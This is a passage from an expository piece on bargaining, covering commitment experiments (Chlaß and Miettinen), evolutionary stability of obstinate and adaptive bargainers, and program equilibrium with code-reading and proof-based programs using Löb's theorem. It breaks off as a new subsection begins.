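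Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders who alone could commit exploited their advantage less aggressively than ultimatum proposers did. The proposers offered 40% on average, and in the later rounds about 80% of them tried to keep more than half. About 80% of the responders claimed 5 or 6 euros in the later rounds.

That comparison depends on whether the proposer's share includes the 2 euros they would get from an impasse. Since the proposer would have those 2 euros anyway, an agreement to split the 12 euros adds only 10. A responder who claims 6 euros takes 60% of this gain, while a proposer who keeps 7.2 euros gains 5.2, or 52%. By this measure, the responders were no less aggressive than the proposers. Both groups still claimed far less than the theory predicts.

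The proposers' behaviour was further from the prediction when both sides could commit. The theory predicts that proposers will stay uncommitted, but by the last rounds nearly all of them committed to 5 or 6 euros, as did nearly all the responders. In the final round the two groups' claims were statistically indistinguishable. Responders claimed about a third of a euro less than when they alone could commit. About a fifth of responders kept claiming 7 euros or more when only they could commit, but such claims almost disappeared when proposers could commit too.

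The table compares, in euros, the predicted payoffs with Chlaß and Miettinen's estimates for the end of the experiment. The estimates come from fitted trends, so the last column adds up to slightly more than 12.

| | Ultimatum game | Only the responder commits | Both commit at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted payoff, proposer | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted payoff, responder | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Estimated payoff, proposer | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
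| Estimated payoff, responder | 3.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

Commitment raised responders' earnings by over 2 euros compared with the ultimatum game. Proposers' final payoffs did not differ detectably between the two games, although in theory the responders' gain should have come from them. Proposers kept a smaller share of each agreement but reached agreement more often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

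By the last rounds, pairs were about 21 percentage points more likely to agree when only the responder could commit than in the ultimatum game, and about 26 points more likely when both could. Nearly every pair in these two versions agreed by then, which implies that roughly a quarter of ultimatum games still ended without agreement. Agreement did not become significantly more common with experience in the ultimatum game. One possible reason is that an ultimatum proposer has to guess how little each new responder will accept, while a proposer who sees a binding minimum can match it.

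Responders never gained the large advantage over proposers that the theory predicts. When only responders could commit, the two sides earned about the same over the whole experiment. The paper's conclusion that responders earned more conflicts with its own statistical test, which found no difference. When both sides could commit, proposers earned 0.35 euros more than responders on average. Early impasses could explain this gap, because each one paid the proposer 2 euros and the responder nothing.

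The ability to commit also seems to have helped the proposers. At the end of the experiment, they earned about 0.38 euros more when both sides could commit than when only the responder could, although in theory they should have earned the same.

### Four explanations

Chlaß and Miettinen first consider inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes for their own sake, which explains why responders reject small offers and why proposers avoid making them. They argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because responders' commitments clustered much more tightly around an even split than ultimatum proposals did, although the two roles had nearly mirror-image incentives. The 2 euros weaken this argument somewhat, since they make it cheaper for a proposer to refuse an unequal deal.

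Another possibility is that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. Economists call the formal version quantal response equilibrium. If a responder claims 9, the proposer loses only 1 euro by refusing, since agreeing would bring 3 and an impasse brings 2. Refusing a claim of 6 would cost the proposer 4 euros. A responder should therefore expect more refusals of large claims and ask for less than 10. This fits the results when only the responder can commit. But when both can commit, the proposer has even more reason to wait, because the responder's claim might be a mistake. The theory then predicts that proposers will commit to less than responders, but in the experiment they committed to the same amount.

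The third explanation is reciprocity, the tendency to reward kindness and punish unkindness. In Chlaß and Miettinen's simple model, a player becomes spiteful if the other side's move has made it impossible for that player to get half. A spiteful player values each euro taken from the other side at a fraction θ of a euro. The model fits well if θ is two thirds.

Suppose a responder commits to 7 euros, leaving the proposer with 5. By refusing, the proposer gives up 3 euros and makes the responder lose 7. That loss is worth about 4.7 euros to the proposer, more than the 3 they give up, so they refuse. A claim of 6 provokes no spite and the proposer accepts it, so the responder's best commitment is 6.

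Now suppose an ultimatum proposer offers 5 euros and keeps 7. Refusing would cost the responder 5 euros and take only 5 from the proposer, who still gets 2 if there is no deal. The proposer's loss is worth about 3.3 euros to the responder, so the responder accepts. The responder would also accept 4, where refusing is worth as much as it costs, but would refuse 3. The proposer therefore offers 4. The same tendency to punish leads to an even split when the responder commits and an 8–4 split in the ultimatum game.

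In general, the lowest offer a responder accepts in this model is 10θ/(1 + θ), and the highest claim above 6 that a proposer tolerates is 10/(1 + θ). If an impasse paid both sides nothing, the 10 in both formulas would become 12. With θ at two thirds, a proposer could then keep 7.2 euros in the ultimatum game, and a responder who committed first could claim the same amount. In the model, the difference between the two versions therefore comes entirely from the 2 euros the proposer gets at an impasse. Chlaß and Miettinen did not vary that payment, so their experiment can't show whether the students' behaviour depended on it in the same way.

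Reciprocity is also consistent with the pattern the students settled into, in which both sides commit to 6. Neither side provokes the other, and claiming more would lead to an impasse. But in the model, a proposer who expects the other side to claim 6 earns just as much by waiting, so the model doesn't explain why proposers committed.

The last explanation is a concern for equality of opportunity: people care how many real choices they have compared with the other side. An ultimatum proposer can choose among offers with many different payoffs, while the responder can only accept or reject. A responder who minds this may want a larger share as compensation. Commitments reduce the imbalance by removing some of the proposer's options. If both sides commit to 6, each has only two possible payoffs, from the even split or from an impasse.

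To test this, Chlaß and Miettinen gave the students a questionnaire about the moral arguments they use. Some arguments appealed to equal rights under a social contract, which earlier work had linked to a concern for equal opportunity. Responders who relied more on these arguments set higher minimums in the ultimatum game. When only the responder could commit, proposers who relied on these arguments demanded less for themselves, but this effect shrank as the responder's claim rose and disappeared at about 6. This fits the idea that proposers compensate a responder who has fewer choices, but stop once the responder has removed enough of the proposers' own choices.

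Other results fit less well. Ultimatum proposers who favoured these arguments at first demanded more for themselves instead of compensating the responder, and this effect faded to about zero only by the final round. Chlaß and Miettinen suggest that these proposers may at first have seen the responder as more powerful. The questionnaire also provides only correlations, and the researchers examined many of them. They think reciprocity and equality of opportunity best fit the overall pattern, but they did not design the experiment to separate the two.

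People might also have split evenly because they wanted to appear fair. Chlaß and Miettinen mention this possibility but leave a formal model for later work.

### Weak commitments and hired bargainers

In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders choose how binding their commitments would be, which the Jena students could not do. Responders set both a minimum acceptable offer and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. As with the forfeit in Schelling's house sale, a low penalty gives only partial protection.

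Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty large enough to make their commitment fully credible, even though proposers were more likely to give in and offer more to responders who did. Women and people averse to inequality were more likely to choose partial commitments. Inequality-averse responders may feel less need for a large penalty because they would dislike accepting a small share anyway, but proposers can't see that dislike.

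Responders might also have chosen weak commitments to leave room for a deal in case the proposer had a high minimum too. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling some responders the proposer's minimum in advance. The results suggested that leaving room for a deal was unlikely to be the reason. Chlaß and Miettinen instead varied whether proposers could also commit, and responders claimed less when proposers had that power.

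Earlier experiments also found that visible commitments affect offers. *Pre-commitment and personality* (Schmitt, Shupp and colleagues, 2008) found that proposers offered more when responders stated a binding minimum. *That's my final offer! Bargaining behavior with costly delay and credible commitment* (Swope, Cadigan and Schmitt, 2014) found that proposers could use commitment to raise their own payoffs, contrary to the standard prediction. The effect was strongest when one party had to bargain with several others who might hold out for more.

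People can also try to commit by sending a delegate. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, tested this in an ultimatum game. As Chlaß and Miettinen summarise the results, sending a delegate helped either side when its opponent could see what the delegate stood to gain. But when a responder used a delegate and the proposer could not observe the arrangement, the responder's share fell. Proposers expected the delegate to accept tougher terms than the responder would have. This illustrates Schelling's requirement that the other side be able to see a commitment.

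Proposers earned more with a delegate even though the delegate gave them no extra power to commit, so Fershtman and Gneezy conclude that commitment isn't the only reason to use one. Another reason may be that responders are reluctant to hurt a third person. In Schmitt and colleagues' experiment, responders behaved more like the self-interested players of game theory when rejecting an offer would also penalise a bystander. A delegate who loses money when a deal fails could have a similar effect.

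### Motives that a program need not share

Inequality aversion, reciprocity, concern for equal opportunity and the wish to look fair all depend on what a bargainer values. A program written only to maximise its owner's points has none of these motives. If such a program played the proposer in Jena and saw a commitment to 9, it would take the remaining 3 euros. A responder that knew this would have no reason to stop at 6. The moderate claims that responders made when only they could commit are therefore weak evidence about how programs would bargain.

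Mistakes don't depend on a sense of fairness. Even if a program follows its instructions exactly, its designer can misjudge the opponent or write a faulty rule. If the other side would lose little by refusing a large claim, even a small chance of error is a reason to claim less.

The even split when both sides could commit may not require human motives either. Two self-interested players who each expect the other to claim 6 can do no better than claim 6 themselves. A proposer gains nothing in that round by committing instead of waiting, but if most proposers commit to 6, responders who claim more will usually get nothing. Proposers who commit may teach responders to claim less, which would benefit every proposer those responders meet later. This could explain why claims of 7 or more persisted only when proposers had no power to commit, although the experiment did not test it directly.

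An owner could also write a program that refuses to accept less than half. If the other side could read and trust that instruction, it would have the same reason to make a fair offer as if it were bargaining with a person who resents unfair ones.

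## Does the advantage of committing survive evolutionary selection?

Owners of bargaining programs can see how well other programs do. If they copy the ones that earn more, some ways of bargaining will spread and others will die out. Evolutionary game theory studies this process, in which successful strategies become more common without anyone having to work out the best one.

Its standard model is the replicator dynamics. Members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each follows a fixed strategy, or type. A type's share of the population changes as follows:

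rate of change = current share × (the type's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

The model comes from biology, but Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) point out in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* that researchers have since derived it from imitation and from reinforcement learning.

In a simple model, a population contains obstinate and adaptive agents, who meet in pairs to divide 100 points. An obstinate agent demands 70 from every opponent. An adaptive agent recognises its opponent's type, settles for 30 against an obstinate agent, and splits evenly with another adaptive one. Two obstinate agents get nothing from each other. If o is the obstinate share of the population, an obstinate agent averages 70(1 − o) points and an adaptive agent averages 30o + 50(1 − o).

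| Obstinate share | Obstinate type earns | Adaptive type earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 48 | 49.5 |
| 40% | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 70% | 21 | 36 | 25.5 |

The obstinate type earns more than average and spreads when it makes up less than 40% of the population, and it earns less than average and shrinks when it makes up more. So from any starting mix of the two types, the population settles at 40% obstinate, with everyone earning 42.

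The obstinate type survives but loses its advantage. The first few obstinate agents earned nearly 70 points each because almost everyone they met gave way. As they multiplied, they met each other more often. When they make up 40% of the population, 16% of all meetings are between two obstinate agents and end in an impasse, so the average payoff is 8 points below the 50 that everyone would get from an even split.

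Greedier demands leave everyone with less. An obstinate type that demands d points, where d is more than 50, settles at a share of (d − 50)/50 of the population, and everyone earns d(100 − d)/50 points. If it demands 90, it makes up 80% of the population and everyone earns 18.

### Which populations resist newcomers?

The replicator dynamics only change the shares of types that are already present, so theorists also study whether a population would last if a few agents tried something new. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare newcomer earns less. This happens if the newcomer earns less against the established strategy, or if it earns the same there but less than the established strategy does against newcomers. Neutral stability is a weaker condition that lets newcomers do equally well but not better.

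In a population where everyone demands 50, a newcomer demanding 70 earns nothing, since nobody gives way, and one demanding 30 earns only 30. But an adaptive newcomer earns 50 in every encounter, the same as everyone else. The fair population is therefore neutrally stable but not evolutionarily stable, and adaptive types can accumulate by chance.

A few adaptive agents do no harm, but each one would give in to a greedy demand. If a fraction a of the population is adaptive and the rest demand 50, a newcomer demanding all 100 points earns 100a, while everyone else earns 50. The newcomer does better once more than half the population is adaptive. A newcomer demanding 70 does better only if more than 71% of the population is adaptive.

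In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) built this trade-off into a model with many obstinate types and one adaptive type. He found that when the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate types that insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split. According to Dawid and Dermietzel, a population in this model is neutrally stable when more than half the agents demand exactly half the pie and the rest are adaptive.

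The 40% mix isn't among them, because greedier types can invade it. A newcomer demanding 71 averages 42.6 and one demanding 100 averages 60, while everyone else earns 42. A type demanding 50 can't invade, because it gets nothing from the obstinate 40% and 50 from the adaptive 60%, for an average of 30.

A type demanding 100 always earns more than one demanding 70 and gradually replaces it. It then earns twice as much as the adaptive type, which gets 50 from its own kind and nothing from agents demanding 100. The adaptive type dies out, after which nobody earns anything. At that point, a few agents demanding 50 do no worse than the others, and they earn 50 whenever they meet each other. The equal split can therefore replace the 40% mix, but on this path only after everyone's earnings have fallen to zero.

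The argument requires the adaptive type to yield even to a demand for all 100 points, as Dawid and Dermietzel assume, although it gains nothing by yielding. If it refused, and demands came in whole points, the largest useful demand would be 99. A population of 98% obstinate types demanding 99 and 2% adaptive types would then resist every newcomer, even though everyone in it earned just under 2 points. Similarly, a rule against claiming more than 70 would make the 40% mix stable. Ellingsen's result therefore depends on a larger claim always being possible.

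Whether the advantage survives also depends on what happens when two adaptive types meet. Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, notes that Ellingsen's adaptive agents respond only to obstinate opponents and not to each other. The model assumes that two adaptive agents split evenly.

Adaptive types can also break up unequal arrangements. According to *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split*, replicator models of the demand game that start from random proportions reach fair division about 62% of the time. Without adaptive types, a population can get stuck with about 57% of agents demanding 70 and 43% demanding 30. Everyone then averages 30, and a newcomer demanding 50 averages only 21. An adaptive newcomer would average about 47, because it would get 70 against agents demanding 30 and 30 against agents demanding 70.

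Khan reaches the equal split from different assumptions. His agents don't recognise their opponents. They look at a sample of past demands and respond by a rule, which can be almost anything, except that if everyone in the sample demanded x, the agent must demand either x or 100 − x. Khan shows that no population of such rules can make every newcomer do worse. The only populations in which newcomers can never do better are those where everyone demands exactly half.

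### When the size of the pie is uncertain

A fixed demand is riskier when the size of the pie varies, because it can be too high for a small pie and too low for a large one. Ellingsen found that in a sufficiently noisy environment, adaptive types and greedy obstinate types survive together, and some bargains end in conflict. An earlier version of the paper (Ellingsen 1995) explains that greedy types do well when others are flexible.

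A case much simpler than Ellingsen's model illustrates the mechanism. The pie is equally likely to be 80 or 120 points. Obstinate types demand a number of points without knowing the pie's size, while adaptive types see both the pie and the opponent's demand. If everyone is obstinate and demands 50, they reach an impasse over every small pie and average 25. If everyone demands 40 instead, they always agree but leave 40 points unclaimed whenever the pie is large. An adaptive newcomer to the second population gets 40 from a small pie and 80 from a large one, so it averages 60 while the others earn 40.

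Adaptive types therefore spread, and an obstinate type that demands 80 can then exploit them. It gets 80 from every adaptive opponent and leaves the opponent either nothing or 40. The population can settle at 60% obstinate and 40% adaptive, with both types averaging 32. No other fixed demand does better against this mix. A type demanding 40 averages 28, and one demanding 120 averages 24. Over a third of meetings now end in an impasse.

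Uncertainty doesn't always help the adaptive type. According to Khan's summary of Ellingsen's paper, a stable population consists only of fair types when there is some variation in the size of the pie. According to Ellingsen's abstract, adaptive types return only when the noise is large enough.

### How an equal split breaks down

In Ellingsen's stable populations, the adaptive share can drift above one half. Dawid and Dermietzel ran computer simulations to see how this drift would affect the equal split. They paired 100 agents at random in each of 50,000 periods. An agent could demand any multiple of a tenth of the pie or be adaptive. Agents occasionally copied others who had earned more, but an agent changing strategy had a 1% chance of picking one at random instead. If two demands left part of the pie unclaimed, the agents divided the whole pie in proportion to their demands.

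Without the adaptive type, nearly everyone soon demanded half and kept doing so. With it, the equal split lasted for long stretches but repeatedly broke down. In one typical run, demands stayed close to half until about period 25,000, and then frequent disagreement kept earnings low for almost 10,000 periods.

The breakdown began shortly before period 20,000, when many agents switched from demanding half to being adaptive. They switched partly by chance and partly because adaptive agents could exploit a few agents that were briefly demanding only 20%. The switch was harmless at first because everyone was still splitting evenly. Around period 23,000, a few random changes produced agents that demanded everything. These agents earned a great deal from the adaptive agents, so others copied them until almost no adaptive agents were left.

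The population began to recover when pairs of matching demands appeared, such as 70 and 30, and adaptive agents did well among them. But the return of adaptive agents made it profitable to demand everything again, and the population collapsed once more. This cycle repeated until the population happened to fill up with agents demanding half.

How badly a population fared depended on how its agents learned. In one set of simulations, each agent copied the most successful member of a random group of 5, 30 or 100. The table gives the average distance between demands and an even split, in points out of 100.

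| When agents reconsider their strategies | Group of 5 | Group of 30 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together, every 50 periods | 21.9 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| All together, every 5 periods | 8.9 | 7.7 | 5.0 |
| Separately, every 50 periods on average | 15.6 | 16.9 | 8.3 |
| Separately, every 5 periods on average | 13.1 | 7.3 | 4.1 |

Agents that could observe more of the others stayed closer to an even split in nearly every comparison. Strong imitation made the population uniform, which left less time for fair and adaptive types to mix. Breakdowns were more frequent in the run with the strongest imitation, but they were much shorter. In the first row, average earnings rose from 29.7 points with groups of 5 to 46 with groups of 100.

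Reconsidering more often helped in most cases, because agents could abandon greedy demands sooner. It hurt when all agents copied the single most successful one at the same time, because an agent judged on only five bargains might just have been lucky in its opponents.

Dawid and Dermietzel describe an earlier simulation by Jeffrey Carpenter that stayed close to the replicator dynamics, with 1,000 agents and no random changes of strategy. Stability in the idealised model therefore doesn't guarantee that an equal split will last in a small population whose members keep experimenting.

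### When adapting has a cost

Recognising an opponent and working out a reply may take effort. If this lowers their score by even 1 point per meeting, adaptive newcomers to a population that demands half earn 49 while everyone else earns 50, instead of tying with them. Selection would then work against the drift that made the simulated populations vulnerable. Dawid and Dermietzel included no such penalty, so their results don't show how large it would have to be to prevent breakdowns.

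If greedy types are already established, a penalty for being adaptive lowers everyone's payoff. In the earlier example, a 5-point penalty raises the obstinate share from 40% to 50%, and both types end up with 35 points instead of 42.

Economists studied bargaining with obstinate opponents before they asked where such opponents come from. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two sides that exchange offers over time, each of which might be a type that never changes its demand. Ordinary bargainers therefore have a reason to imitate that type and wait for the other side to give in, so agreement may come late. The delay disappears as obstinate types become very rare. In that limit, if many kinds of obstinate type are possible, the shares depend on patience, and a bargainer that discounts the future twice as heavily as its opponent gets half as much.

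In *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*, Abreu and Sethi let selection determine which obstinate types exist. Rational players' greater sophistication lowers their payoffs, and however small this loss is, a stable population must contain some obstinate types. The running example suggests why. If everyone is adaptive and loses 1 point for it, a newcomer that simply demands 50 avoids the loss.

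Abreu and Sethi find that stability restricts which obstinate types can coexist but doesn't determine how well the population does. Stable outcomes range from immediate agreement to the loss of everything being divided. Obstinate types are most common at the two extremes, where the bargainers waste either almost nothing or almost everything. The survival of commitment therefore doesn't mean that it benefits the population, or even the agents that commit.

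A newer model also produces a wide range of outcomes, although it leaves out selection. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) lets stubborn players choose their own initial demands. When stubborn players are rare, any feasible payoff for either type of player can arise in equilibrium. When they are common, the two sides either agree at once or wait a long time.

### Refusing low offers

Selection works differently in the ultimatum game, where only one side makes a proposal. If proposers can't tell who would refuse, a responder that refuses low offers only loses points. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) explains that in a simple model, responders evolve to accept every positive offer and proposers to offer the minimum or nothing.

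A visible commitment reverses this. Suppose proposers offer 1 point to ordinary responders and 40 to those they recognise as refusing less than 40. A committed responder whom proposers recognise with probability v averages 40v points, while an ordinary responder gets 1, so the committed responder does better when v is above 2.5%. Committed responders don't block each other's deals, as two obstinate types do in the demand game, because each faces a proposer that can adapt.

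Akdeniz and van Veelen note that proposers who can choose their partners will prefer responders who refuse fewer offers. This limits how much a responder can demand without losing partners.

Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that human anger at unfair offers evolved as this kind of commitment. They point out that people reject unequal offers less often when a computer generates them, which a fixed dislike of unequal outcomes wouldn't explain.

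A rival explanation doesn't require anyone to recognise a committed responder. When nearly all offers are higher, responders who would refuse an offer of 1 point lose almost nothing, so selection is slow to remove them. Even a fairly small group of these responders can raise offers. If 10% of responders refuse anything below 10, a proposer keeps 89.1 points on average by offering 1, and 90 by offering 10.

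The best-known models of this kind need more than slow selection. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2023), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, found that biased mutations drove the results in two of them. If mutants' minimum acceptable offers are drawn at random from the whole range, most will be above the current low level, so mutation itself pushes the average up. Akdeniz and van Veelen built versions without this bias and compared them with the minimum offers that people accept in experiments. The models in which refusing brought no evolutionary benefit all failed to match the data. They conclude only that commitment remains a possible explanation.

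Commitment of this kind can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Konrad and Morath (2016) studied take-it-or-leave-it offers between parties with incomplete information. In the evolutionarily stable outcome, responders turn down some offers that would leave them better off than no deal. Proposers may make better offers as a result, but the parties trade less often than fully rational ones would.

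### Pretending to be committed

If a display of commitment brings better offers, agents can gain by making the display without the commitment. Akdeniz and van Veelen acknowledge that once committed types are established, a mutant that only seems committed would have an advantage if noise or differences between agents occasionally test the commitment.

Suppose that in an ultimatum game over 100 units, every responder displays a minimum of 40, but some are mimics who would accept anything. As long as proposers believe the display, both kinds get 40. If proposers occasionally offer 1, mimics accept it while committed responders refuse and get nothing, so mimics slowly spread. Offering 40 earns a proposer 60 for certain, while offering 1 earns 99 against a mimic and nothing against a committed responder. Once mimics make up more than about 61% of responders, offering 1 earns more on average,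 and the display no longer secures an offer of 40.

Mimics can do even more harm in the demand game. In the earlier mix of 40% obstinate types demanding 70 and 60% adaptive types, a mimic could look obstinate but settle for 30 when its opponent looks obstinate too. It would get 70 from adaptive types and 30 from obstinate ones, averaging 54, compared with 42 for the other two types.

The mimic replaces the adaptive type, because it does just as well against opponents that look obstinate and better against those that don't. But two mimics both back down and leave 40 points unclaimed. With only these types, the population ends up about 57% obstinate and 43% mimics, and everyone earns 30. The obstinate type persists, and mimicry lowers everyone's earnings by another 12 points.

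People do pretend to be obstinate when it benefits them. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran laboratory experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model and added players that refused to lower their demands. Participants imitated these players, broadly as the theory predicts.

Penalties can make it less attractive to fake a commitment. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models two firms that choose between technologies and each benefit if they choose different ones. A firm can pay to propose an agreement about who will use which. "Fake committers" accept the agreement, break it, and must then compensate a partner that kept its word. Ogbo and colleagues conclude, as earlier work on cooperation had, that such agreements help only if enforcement is strong enough and the benefits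 justify the cost of arranging them.

Faking has little point in their game, since a firm that breaks the agreement ends up using the same technology as its competitor. A bargainer that fakes a commitment to 70, however, gains directly if the other side believes it, so deterring fakes in bargaining requires a heavier penalty or better detection.

### Conditions that favour greedy demands

Noise helps adaptive types enter a population, while a penalty for adapting hinders them. When the pie's size is known, any penalty, however small, keeps them out of a population that demands half. In the example with pies of 80 and 120, an adaptive newcomer earned 20 points more than the agents demanding 40, so only a penalty above 20 points would keep it out. Greedy types can profit only if other agents give way, so their success depends on this balance.

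To give way, an agent must also recognise that its opponent is obstinate. Suppose adaptive types do so with probability r and otherwise demand 50. In a population of adaptive types, a newcomer demanding 70 averages 70r, which is more than 50 only if r is above 71%. For a newcomer demanding everything, r need only be above 50%. Better recognition therefore helps greedy types, at least while most other agents adapt. Programs that can read each other's code could recognise an opponent far more reliably than people can.

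The same calculation applies to the order of moves. The two sides are playing the ultimatum game if the second always learns of the first's demand before choosing its own, and the demand game if it never does. Fischer, Güth and Pull (2007), in *Evolution in Imperfect Commitment Bargaining*, connect these games by continuously varying the first side's commitment power. They analyse whether selection favours bargainers who react strategically to this power or those who ignore it, as participants in experiments may do.

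A simplified version suggests why the answer could depend on how much power the first mover has. Suppose a second mover that hasn't seen the first demand asks for 50. A first mover that ignores its power also demands 50 and always gets it. A strategic first mover can get 99 whenever the other side sees its demand, so demanding 99 earns more on average only if that happens more than about half the time. Below that level, both types of first mover demand 50 and earn the same, so selection favours neither. A full analysis would also allow the second mover's demand of 50 to change with the probability that it sees the first demand.

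Selection might also change the rules of bargaining. *Sequential versus independent commitment* analyses how rational parties would bargain under each possible set of rules, then determines which rules are evolutionarily stable. Ultimatum bargaining survives only when uncertainty about the size of the pie is considerable but not maximal. The order of moves that lets a party profit from committing first may therefore not last.

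## How does readable code make a commitment credible?

In the ultimatum game, B's threat to reject a low offer fails because B decides again once the offer has arrived, and by then accepting pays better. Suppose instead that B's owner leaves the decision to a one-line program, "reject anything below 99", that A can read and nobody can replace. A can see that the program will refuse an offer of 10 whether or not refusing is in B's interest, so A offers 99 and keeps 1.

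The line changes A's offer only if A can read it. In a hidden program it would be useless, like a union's secret resolve to strike, because it can't raise the offer and loses points whenever the offer is low. A would therefore expect a hidden program to accept anything, and would offer 1.

The main change readable code brings to credibility is that a threat or promise can be believable even if carrying it out would only hurt the side that made it. The program's owner chooses in advance what it will do, and the other side can check that choice by reading the code. The house buyer in Schelling's example, by contrast, needed a forfeit so that refusing would be his best choice when the time came.

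B's advantage depends on A reading the program while A can still respond. In Filan's (2026) interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a computer scientist, compares this one-sided transparency to games with a leader and a follower. An auctioneer who publishes the rule for picking the winner is in B's position, because the bidders read the rule and adapt to it.

Now suppose both owners submit readable programs at the same time. A's program offers 40 of the 100 points to any responder, and B's rejects anything below 50. Both commitments are equally believable, but A would keep 60 and B requires at least 50, so there is no deal. Because neither owner saw the other's program in time to adapt, the ultimatum game has turned back into a demand game.

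| Programs the other side can read before choosing | Result in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|
| None | A keeps 99 |
| Only A's | A keeps 99 |
| Only B's | B gets 99 |
| Both, submitted at the same time | Any division, or an impasse |

The owners can't adapt in the last case, but their programs can, because each reads the other's code before acting. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither owner would gain by submitting a different program. Researchers have developed three main ways for a program to make its demand depend on another program. It can compare the other program's text with its own, prove something about what the other program will do, or run the other program to see what it does.

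### Matching the other program's text

The simplest conditional program for dividing 100 points is this one:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine:
    demand 50
otherwise:
    demand 100
```

Suppose two owners are dividing 100, and each submits a program that demands 50 if the other program's text is identical to its own and 100 otherwise. Two copies demand 50 each. An owner who submits anything else faces a demand for 100 and gets nothing, so the two copies form a program equilibrium. The program needs its own text to make the comparison. If the rules of the game don't supply it, the author can use a quine, a standard programming trick that lets a program reproduce its own text. The owners could also agree on an unequal division by both submitting a program that demands 60 when it bargains for A and 40 when it bargains for B.

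In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) credit J. V. Howard with introducing program equilibrium in 1988, before Tennenholtz formalised it further. Preston McAfee had described the same kind of program in 1984. These authors applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each does better by not cooperating. In Oesterheld's version, each player can keep $1 or give the other player $3. Keeping always earns a player $1 more than giving, so both keep and get $1 each, although they would get $3 each if both gave.

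A program that gives only to exact copies of itself solves this. If both owners submit it, both get $3, and an owner who switches to any other program gets at most $1. Each program is in effect a promise to give if the other does, and each can verify the other's promise by reading its code.

This method fails unless the two texts match exactly. If one owner types an extra space, both programs demand 100 and neither side gets anything. The same happens if one owner rewrites the rule as "if the texts differ, demand 100; otherwise demand 50", even though its meaning hasn't changed. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) consider giving the program a list of acceptable texts, but object that someone would still have to decide in advance which programs belong on the list.

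Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. In a prisoner's dilemma tournament for short programs that Filan took part in, many programs cooperated with any opponent containing a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalls that the winner of an earlier tournament contained the words that other programs checked for and defected anyway. Like the mimics in the evolutionary models, it displayed a commitment it didn't have.

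### Proving what the other program will do

A program can avoid depending on exact wording by reasoning about the other program's behaviour:

```
search for a proof that the other program,
        when it faces me, demands at most 50
if the search finds one:
    demand 50
otherwise:
    demand 100
```

A proof here is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by fixed rules, so a program can check it. The usual axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, which describe the whole numbers. They are enough for reasoning about programs because logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers.

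Barasz and colleagues call the prisoner's dilemma version of this program FairBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version with a limited search. As long as the axioms prove nothing false, the bargaining version demands 50 only when the other side is demanding 50 or less, so whenever it demands 50, it gets 50.

When two copies of the program bargain with each other, both proof searches succeed and both copies demand 50. This outcome is harder to predict because the first copy looks for a proof about the second, whose demand depends on whether it finds a proof about the first. It seems that neither proof could get started, and if both searches failed, both copies would demand 100. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty about the prisoner's dilemma version, and around 95% of them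 expected the search to fail.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to any system of axioms that includes Peano arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself.

The condition may sound trivial, since whatever the axioms prove ought to be true. But a system usually can't prove this about itself. Take P to be "0 = 1". Proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would amount to proving that the axioms never lead to a contradiction, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself. The condition therefore holds only for special statements, and the two programs' code creates one. Let P be the statement "both programs demand 50":

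1. Suppose a proof of P exists. Each program then finds a proof that the other demands at most 50, and its code tells it to demand 50. So both demand 50, and P is true.
2. Step 1 relies only on the text of the two programs, so the axioms can prove it. They therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, both searches find what they are looking for, and both programs demand 50.

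The theorem itself depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence G that states, "If G is provable, then both programs demand 50." The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose G is provable. The axioms can then also prove that G is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together with G, this gives a proof that both programs demand 50.
2. If there is a proof that both programs demand 50, their code makes them do so. Combined with step 1, this means that if G is provable, both programs demand 50.
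3. That is exactly what G states, so steps 1 and 2 are a proof of G.
4. Since G is provable, step 2 implies that both programs demand 50.

Each of these steps follows from the axioms, so the result is a finite proof that the programs can find. The proof doesn't have to follow an endless chain in which each program analyzes the other's analysis.

A search through all possible proofs might never finish, so Critch and colleagues limit it to proofs up to a certain length and use a version of Löb's theorem that allows for the limit. Ten characters are too few to prove even that a one-line program demanding 100 will demand 100, while a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be ample. Two copies of the proving program succeed once the limit is high enough, and Filan and Oesterheld note that the two sides' limits don't have to be equal.

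Barasz and colleagues show that the two programs can also be written in different programming languages and use somewhat different axioms. The method doesn't require certainty either. Suppose each program in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates 95% of the time if it can prove that the other cooperates at least 95% of the time. Critch and colleagues' theorem implies that both then cooperate at least 90% of the time.

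### Looking for the wrong proof

A small change to the program reverses the result:

```
search for a proof that the other program,
        when it faces me, demands more than 50
if the search finds one:
    demand 100
otherwise:
    demand 50
```

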